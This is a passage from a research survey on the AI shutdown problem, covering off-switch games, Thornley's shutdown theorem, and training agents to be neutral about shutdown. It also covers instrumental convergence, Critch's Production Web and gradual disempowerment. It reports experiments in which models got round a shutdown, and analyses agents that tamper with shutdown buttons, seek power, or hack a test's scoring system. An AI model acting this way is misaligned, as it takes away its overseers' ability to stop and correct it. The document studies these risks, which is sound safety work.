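In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the AI learns a person's utility function from her choices. If she makes mistakes, the AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, a longer work by the same researchers, tests this in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices. An AI that computed a single best estimate of her utility never deferred to her, while AIs that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

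If asking a human has any drawback, however small, an AI that is certain what she wants never asks, even if she never makes mistakes. The simple argument for deferring to her fails here because it assumes that deferring has no drawback.

The same researchers found that forced choices can make gaps in a person's preferences look like errors, which matters for shutdown. Suppose a person can't rank privacy against convenience and chooses differently from day to day when forced to. An AI that was certain of her average preference would treat the variation as mistakes and conclude that it should stop asking her. Letting her say that she can't compare the options removes this problem. If she is rational, deferring to her is then never worse than acting or switching off. This guarantee is weaker than the original, because an AI that adopts her gaps may also have no preference between deferring and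 acting.

### Thornley's theorem and his proposal

Thornley's shutdown theorem also covers agents with goals other than doing what is best for a human, the only goal considered so far. Its six conditions, listed in the first section, include that the agent plans by backward induction and that it has no objection to tampering with the shutdown button in itself.

An agent that meets these conditions will prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to cause the button to be pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed. For example, suppose the agent prefers the unpressed outcome and people would press the button half the time. If the agent can cut that to 10%, tampering raises its chance of the outcome it prefers from 50% to 90%. The agent will tamper however small the benefit. Thornley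 also argues that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one outcome to the other.

He therefore proposes that agents should have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such an agent would rather collect three coins than two before shutting down at noon, but it has a preferential gap between collecting two coins before shutting down at noon and collecting ten before shutting down at midnight.

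The table uses invented numbers to show how the gap could protect the button. The agent can leave the button alone or spend time hiding it, which costs the agent one coin.

| | Coins if it shuts down early | Coins if it shuts down late | Chance of early shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the button | 5 | 10 | 90% |
| Hides the button | 4 | 9 | 10% |

A maximizer that values only coins hides the shutdown button, because this gives it 8.5 coins on average instead of 5.5. An agent that compares the plans separately for each trajectory length leaves the button alone, because hiding it loses a coin whether the agent shuts down early or late. Lacking a preference between trajectories of different lengths isn't enough to guarantee this behavior, because the agent also has to compare lotteries length by length.

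*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* proposes a different solution, which drops continuity instead of completeness. The AI ranks obeying its shutdown instruction absolutely above its other tasks. A large bonus for obedience wouldn't be enough, because if obedience were worth 100 and each task 10, eleven extra tasks would outweigh it. But the ranking only determines what the AI does once it has an instruction. If it could perfectly obey either of two instructions, it might still prefer the one that let it finish more work, and so try to influence which one people gave.

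### Training an agent to have the gap

Researchers have tried to train agents to have Thornley's preferences by discounting an agent's reward when it repeats a length it has already chosen. Thorstad describes the latest version, which Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, published in 2026. The agents move around small grids collecting coins, and can press a button that delays shutdown. Cullen and colleagues score them on two measures:

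- Neutrality is the entropy of the lengths the agent chooses, which is highest when all the lengths are equally likely. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent picks each half the time, 0.47 if it picks one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always picks the same one.
- Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, measured against the best it could have done in a run of the same length and averaged over the lengths it chooses.

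The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures, which shows that training can produce the intended pattern of choices in a simple world. But an agent that picks lengths at random still delays shutdown about half the time when it gives up nothing by doing so. The random choices are meant as evidence that the agent has no preference about length, which should keep it from sacrificing anything to avoid shutdown. An agent that had instead learned to make the lengths equally likely might interfere with a button that people were almost certain to press.

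Thorstad objects that the training makes agents less useful. In one grid, an agent can reach one coin before shutdown and a second only if it presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect both coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5 coins. If delaying shutdown raised the total to 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5, yet its Usefulness score would still be perfect. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

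The agent in the earlier table leaves the shutdown button alone because it ignores how hiding the button would affect how long it runs. This disregard is the source of the agent's safety, but it also causes the drawback shown in the comparison. Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on how often an agent needs to keep itself running to do its job, and on how likely a more ordinary agent would be to resist shutdown.

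### Whether the gap survives a series of choices

Under Petersen's rule, an agent refuses any option worse than one it turned down earlier. The rule could undermine the agent's neutrality about shutdown, although this is an inference, not one of Petersen's results.

Suppose an agent turns down an early shutdown with five coins in favor of a long run. The run goes badly, and the agent now expects to finish with three coins. People then decide to shut it down early after all, which would leave it with four. Because the agent already turned down an early shutdown with five coins, which is better than one with four, the rule doesn't allow it to accept this one. If the agent can block the shutdown button and finish the long run, the rule requires it to do so. It would then behave as though it preferred running longer, although it has no such preference.

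Petersen proved that at least one option stays open in each group of comparable options, which is somewhat reassuring. Runs of the same length form such a group, so the agent could still accept an early shutdown that was as good as the best one it had turned down. But people may need to press the button after a streak of bad luck, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

An agent that forgot its earlier choices would avoid this problem but could again end up with four coins when it might have had five. Developers may therefore have to choose between an agent that never wastes anything and one that stays neutral about shutdown. They could also exempt shutdown from the rule, but the agent would then have to recognise which choices concerned shutdown.

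### Is shutdown resistance as likely as the theorem suggests?

Thorstad thinks researchers have overestimated the shutdown problem. He asks whether an AI about to cause an existential catastrophe would resist shutdown after people had asked it to stop. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone asks, which may not predict what it does once asked. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting he has found on a walk but drops it when told to.

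A shutdown request gives an AI evidence that continuing would be harmful, which could change its behaviour. An AI that cares about people's wishes may also object to tampering with the shutdown button after a request, which would violate one of the theorem's conditions. Thornley has argued that developers would struggle to train this aversion into an agent. Thorstad replies that they would need to do so only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe despite a clear warning, which the theorem doesn't show.

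The first effect can be powerful. In an invented example, an AI expects its plan to gain 10 but sees a 0.1% chance that it will cause a disaster worth −1,000. People ask for shutdown in 90% of disasters and, by mistake, in 5% of harmless cases. A request raises the AI's estimate of the chance of disaster to about 1.8%. Continuing is then worth about −8, so the AI shuts down. But if its initial estimate had been one in 100,000, continuing would still be worth about 9.8 after the request. Thorstad's reply therefore relies on the AI not being wrongly confident, which is the same weakness Neth found in the Off-Switch Game. It also fails if the AI doesn't count the disaster as a loss.

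Thorstad also examines a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. In a new situation with one way to shut down and many ways to continue, continuing is the better choice under most of these functions. Thorstad replies that agents learn general lessons from training, just as someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't be more tempted to steal an albino one just because it has new uses.

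The experimental evidence is mixed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instruction said that shutdown had priority over everything else. Most models were also more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown came in the system prompt than when it came from the user, even though the system prompt is supposed to take precedence.

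Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated resistance to shutdown in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance, and notes that the task involved no serious harm. The models tested date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Their sensitivity to wording suggests that they weren't acting on a stable preference to keep running. This is only partly reassuring, because an operator in an emergency may not find the right wording in time.

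### Threats of shutdown between rival agents

Thornley's proposal concerns one agent and the people who control it. The following extension to several agents is an inference, not a result from any of these papers. It assumes that the agents compare lotteries separately for each trajectory length (the time before shutdown), and that each length remains possible whatever the agents do.

If a rival tells an agent to hand over two coins or be shut down early, a maximizer might well pay to keep running. An agent with Thornley's preferences would refuse, because paying would leave it with two fewer coins however long it ran. A rival that knew this would gain nothing by making the threat. The rival could still make other threats, such as to destroy the agent's coins. It could also bribe the agent with coins, but not with a promise of a longer run.

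However, if the rival benefits from the shutdown itself, it can press the button. The agent won't spend even one coin to protect itself, just as it wouldn't spend one to hide the button from its developers. Its principals would have to guard the button by other means, such as locks, passwords or a separate security system. If they trained the agent to guard the button, it would have a reason to keep people away from it, and would have to distinguish its principals from intruders without error.

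The agent could also be harder to deter. The table gives another example with invented numbers.

| | Coins if it shuts down early | Coins if it shuts down late | Chance of early shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the peace | 2 | 6 | 1% |
| Attacks a rival | 2 | 9 | 50% |

An expected utility maximizer keeps the peace because peace is worth 5.96 coins to it and attacking is worth 5.5. The agent with Thornley's preferences attacks because, compared with keeping the peace, attacking leaves it no worse off if it shuts down early and better off if it shuts down late. The rival's ability to destroy it does not deter it. If its principals care how long it runs, it has also taken a gamble they would have refused.

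An agent with the same gaps but no settled way of comparing lotteries might have no preference about any of these choices. It might give in to one threat and resist the next, and a slightly better offer wouldn't make it more predictable. Rivals would then have to guess whether it would give in, so private information and incompatible demands would be more likely to lead to conflict.

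## Power-seeking and loss of control without a maximizer

Researchers expect AI systems with very different goals to have several things in common, including avoiding shutdown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some things would help an agent achieve its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom lists survival, unchanged goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources, and other writers have added power. For example, an agent that wants paperclips and one that wants more digits of pi could both use a larger data centre.

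Writers usually illustrate the thesis with an expected utility maximizer. But money is also useful to an agent with cyclic preferences, so the thesis might hold for agents that don't maximize anything.

### Counting the outcomes

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in certain environments, most reward functions (rules that score each state of the world) make it optimal for an agent to stay running and keep its options open. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the agent doesn't have to behave optimally, as long as its decision rule is retargetable. A retargetable rule takes an input that sets its aim, such as a utility function. Whenever an input leads the rule to choose from a small set of outcomes, one can rearrange that input so that the rule chooses from a larger set instead. If every such input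 has n rearrangements that do this, and no two rearrangements produce the same new input, then at least n times as many inputs favour the larger set as the smaller one.

This example extends one of theirs from three outcomes to four. An agent can end up shut down or in one of three other outcomes, and we randomly assign them the utilities 10, 6, 3 and 0. The table gives the chance that each agent ends up shut down. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 5, and the error-prone agent follows the earlier model of unreliable choice, with β = 0.2.

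| Utility of shutdown | Maximizer | Minimizer | Satisficer | Error-prone agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 55% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 7% |
| Average | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

All four agents stay out of shutdown 75% of the time, including the minimizer, which always picks the outcome with the lowest utility. Each agent's choice depends only on the utilities, not on which outcomes they belong to. So when utilities are assigned at random, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be chosen, and three of them are not shutdown.

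The theorem counts utility assignments instead of averaging chances. Of the 24 possible assignments, the maximizer favours the other outcomes in 18 and shutdown in 6. The satisficer favours the other outcomes in 12 and is evenly split between them and shutdown in the remaining 12.

Most of the rules that Turner and Tadepalli cover take a utility function as input, but the reasoning also applies to some agents without one. For example, an agent's preferences might contain a cycle. If the agent treats the outcomes alike in every other way and we shuffle which ones are in the cycle, it will again avoid shutdown three times in four.

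Incomplete preferences can change the result. Suppose an agent has two utility functions, each assigned at random, and prefers one outcome to another only if both functions agree. If it picks at random among the outcomes that no other outcome beats, it still shuts down 25% of the time. Under Bewley's rule of inertia, the agent instead keeps its default unless it prefers another outcome. It then shuts down 52% of the time if its default is shutdown, but only 16% of the time if its default is another outcome. So whoever sets such an agent's default strongly influences whether it stays running.

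A rule that makes the same choice whatever its input is not retargetable. If an AI system shut down on request regardless of its other goals, its response to shutdown requests would not be retargetable, though all its other behavior could be.

It also matters whether an agent's aims concern its actions or their results. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game with five possible moves. Suppose four of them would kill the player immediately. If we assign random utilities to the moves themselves, a maximizer picks a fatal move 80% of the time. If we assign random utilities to what the screen could show 1,000 steps later, it will usually pick the safe move, because far more screens are possible if the player survives. An AI system that has habits about how to act but no goals for outcomes may therefore have no tendency to preserve itself.

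### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that results like these fall well short of showing that AI systems would disempower humanity. He separates three claims:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
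- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Goal Realization doesn't establish Goal Pursuit, because agents usually care about more than one thing. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is even harder to establish, because very few of the many people who want more money also want to rule the world.

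Maximization seems most important for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because a maximizer whose utility keeps rising with its resources always has a reason to acquire more. But not all maximizers have this incentive. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, because doing so would delay the milk. Agents that don't maximize can also be dangerous. A satisficer that picks at random among plans that are good enough could pick a catastrophic one. If one in ten of those plans involved seizing power, it would seize power 10% of the time.

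Gallow's main argument concerns Goal Pursuit. He assumes we know nothing about an agent's desires, treats them as randomly drawn, and asks what a maximizer with those desires would choose. With only two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With more than two, he finds that it is biased towards options that leave less to chance and those that allow more choices later. In many simple cases, it is also biased towards keeping its present desires. He finds no general bias towards gaining resources, technology or better reasoning.

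The bias against chance may even favour shutdown. Suppose shutdown has one certain result, while each of three other options could lead to any of four equally likely results, all different. If the agent's desire for each result is an independent draw from the same bell curve, it shuts down 35% of the time instead of 25%. An average of four desires is less likely to be very high than a single desire is, so the certain result is more likely to rank highest. Gallow's proof assumes expected utility, but in this example a cautious agent that squares its probabilities would shut down even more often, because it values the uncertain options less, while an optimistic agent that takes the square root of its probabilities would shut down less often.

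The bias towards having more choices is closer to what Bostrom had in mind. If an agent with random desires can take one of ten prizes, offered one a day, it will pass up the first 90% of the time. But this bias can also lead an agent to risk its life. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can either stay alive and end the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Most randomly drawn desires favour playing, because playing leads to more possible futures.

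An agent's bias towards keeping its desires can be small. Suppose an agent will choose between two prizes, but can first change its desires so that it is certain to take the first prize. There are three possible results, and the agent keeps its desires in two of them, so it keeps them two-thirds of the time. Gallow adds that being more likely to do something is different from being likely to do it. A person asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

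### Whether training resembles a random draw

Thorstad objects to the counting argument mainly because nobody draws an AI system's goals at random. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. One could swap the values he gives to those outcomes, but this doesn't mean he could easily have turned out to prefer robbery. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates more ways to rearrange his values badly, but it doesn't make him more dangerous. Similarly, the goals of an AI system with reasonably good training reflect that training, however many other goals are possible.

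He also objects that the count depends on how one describes the outcomes. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, which an agent can enter but never leave. In the earlier example, if Dreamland had nine states alongside the three other outcomes, a maximizer with random utilities would choose Dreamland 75% of the time. If that prediction is realistic, developers have an easy way to make AI systems safe. If it isn't, because a sophisticated agent would see that the nine states are much alike, then the number of states doesn't predict what the agent will do.

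A defender of the theorem can accept that Dreamland wouldn't work, and explain that developers train AI systems to achieve things in the world, such as finishing a piece of software, and no state in Dreamland contains the finished software. This is a good reason to expect some systems to avoid shutdown, but it relies on what developers train systems to want, and the count of outcomes adds little to it.

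Turner and Tadepalli have a better reply to the complaint that rearranged goals are only hypothetical. Developers want retargetable training methods, meaning ones they can direct at many different tasks. In Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning method called DQN never gets out of the first room, so no change in the rewards can make it look for treasure elsewhere. A method that explores more of the game can produce an agent that stays for a key if keys have the higher reward, and leaves for a sword if developers swap the two rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that increasingly impressive methods will be increasingly retargetable, and that agents trained with them will tend to seek power.

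This reply works well for an AI system that takes on a new goal with each user's instructions. Its users supply the variation in goals that the theorem needs, though their tasks are far from random. But developers can also train a system to stay within certain limits whatever the task. The danger then depends on whether those limits hold in situations that training did not cover.

We can still use the count to see how much training has to achieve. If training made shutdown 27 times as likely to be a maximizer's favourite as each of the three other outcomes, the agent would shut down 90% of the time. With 1,000 other outcomes, the factor would have to be 9,000 to reach the same 90%. That is a large factor, but a general lesson from training, like the earlier one about not stealing snakes, can affect many outcomes at once.

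Thorstad thinks language models already learn such lessons well. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understood the problem, which an older kind of system might not have. It is weaker evidence of what an AI agent would do during a long task, since Zhou and Ackerman found that models' stated preferences hardly affected how well they worked.

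### Processes that continue whoever takes part

People could also lose control to AI systems that never sought it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to continue regardless of who carries out each step. For example, when a group is walking to a restaurant and someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It hardly matters who walks in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the idea, says that roles such as producer and consumer explain these processes better than the particular agents.

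Critch's main story, the Production Web, goes roughly as follows:

1. Technology companies sell software that recommends profitable decisions to managers.
2. Companies that let the software make the decisions can trade and produce faster, so their competitors must automate too or fall behind.
3. Highly automated companies in construction, materials and utilities trade with one another until they no longer need anything from companies outside their network.
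4. Regulators can't keep track of what the companies are doing. Goods are cheap, so it is hard to prove in court that anyone has suffered harm.
5. People eventually agree that the companies' objectives threaten human survival, but by then they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them.
6. The companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

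In other versions, software replaces engineers before managers, or banks automate themselves instead of losing business to digital currencies. The ending is the same because competition keeps replacing slower production methods with faster ones. Critch therefore suggests reducing the competitive pressure as well as giving individual AI systems better goals.

The story requires the companies to be productive, but their software doesn't have to satisfy any of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Competition might make the software more coherent, as Grace expects, but people would lose control either way. In Critch's "flash war" story, which requires even less of the software, two countries set their defence systems to retaliate automatically against any attack, and one system malfunctions. The result is the same if human officers have orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack.

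### Whether aligned agents would stop it

Critics replied that these stories rely on an unstated assumption that the AI is badly misaligned. One asked why an automated chief executive that served its shareholders wouldn't tell the board where things were heading. If AI systems can keep factories supplied with electricity, they could put the same effort into supplying people with food and air. Another critic pointed out that a few governments control a large share of the world economy and have strong reason to prevent their citizens' extinction, provided their AI advisers don't lie to them about the danger.

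The critics also think that looking after people would hardly slow a company's growth. Suppose a company's growth rate is proportional to the share of its income that it reinvests. If its competitors reinvest 99% and it reinvests 95%, spending the difference on people, its share of the economy falls by only about a third while the economy grows 10,000-fold.

Critch answered that the larger disadvantage is the time that supervision takes. In his account, the board at first meets regularly with the automated chief executive to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings make the company sluggish, so the board tells the system to act without meeting first. The system may warn that this will make its decisions worse, but the board goes ahead because other boards are doing the same. If the meetings halved the company's growth rate, it would grow only 100-fold while the economy grew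 10,000-fold, and its share of the economy would fall by 99%. The disagreement depends partly on how much supervision slows a company, which researchers could measure in companies that already use AI agents.

A warning may also not be enough. In the example of the shared pool of computing power, a warning would change nothing unless the agents could make a binding agreement, and the same is true of the boards. So the critics' objection holds only if AI systems are competent enough to foresee the danger, loyal enough to report it, and able to help their principals reach an agreement with rivals.

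Systems that are not coherent maximizers could fail at any of these. An adviser whose answers depend on the order of the options might warn one board and reassure another. In the discussion of Critch's post, one commenter described leaders who trust AI systems with military decisions because the systems do well at other things, even though the systems are poor at bargaining. A critic replied that a system powerful enough to be trusted with nuclear weapons should be able to forecast that risk. This is plausible for a system that is about equally good at everything, but language models that handle difficult tasks have mishandled simple games. Relaxing the coherence assumption therefore does little to weaken Critch's story and makes the main objection to it less convincing.

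### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a related argument about governments and culture as well as companies. It argues that large institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to pass them on. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people. Voting and consumer choice may formally survive but give people less influence.

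Suppose a government gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would cut off most of its income, so it has to take workers seriously. If automation reduces that share to 5%, the government could ignore the same strike.

Losses of influence in one area can then cause losses in others. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of those profits on lobbying and media. A government that depends on those companies for revenue has less reason to restrain them, and people whose news and entertainment come from AI systems may stop objecting. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could eventually lose their influence permanently. This would not require any AI system to seek power or have stable goals.

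An honest AI assistant could tell citizens that they were losing influence and help them organise. This is a reasonable hope early in the process, while people can still vote for a share of the profits or for limits on automation. But an assistant that faithfully serves a company's owners has no reason to protect the company's workers, so aligning every system with its own principal isn't enough.

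The argument may also overstate how much people's security depends on their being useful. Many pensioners no longer work, yet governments support them and political parties compete for their votes. But most workers have pensioner parents and expect to become pensioners themselves, so governments might be less generous if hardly anyone worked.

### What an attack by AI agents would show

Even if AI agents did something that looked like power-seeking, it could be hard to tell whether they had coherent goals. In an invented example, 1,000 agents take a cybersecurity test, and 600 break into an outside company's systems. Their records suggest they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

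Such an attack would be some evidence for Goal Pursuit, since the agents broke into the company's systems as a means to something else. But it wouldn't show that they wanted lasting power, let alone control over people.

The participation of 600 agents would also be weak evidence that they had coherent goals. They might have wanted high scores and expected the information to help. Or training might have rewarded probing scoring programs until some agents did it out of habit, even when it served no further purpose. Others might have copied the agents around them, in which case the 600 could reflect only a few separate decisions. The fact that the other 400 didn't take part wouldn't prove that the agents were incoherent either, because those 400 might have had different information or different parts of the task.

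Researchers could try to separate these explanations by repeating the test in a sealed simulation and telling some agents exactly how the scoring program works. Those agents would have no reason to attack if that information was all they wanted, but they might still attack out of habit. Researchers could also run each agent alone to see how many had been following the others, and reword the instructions to see whether the agents' choices came from a stable preference.
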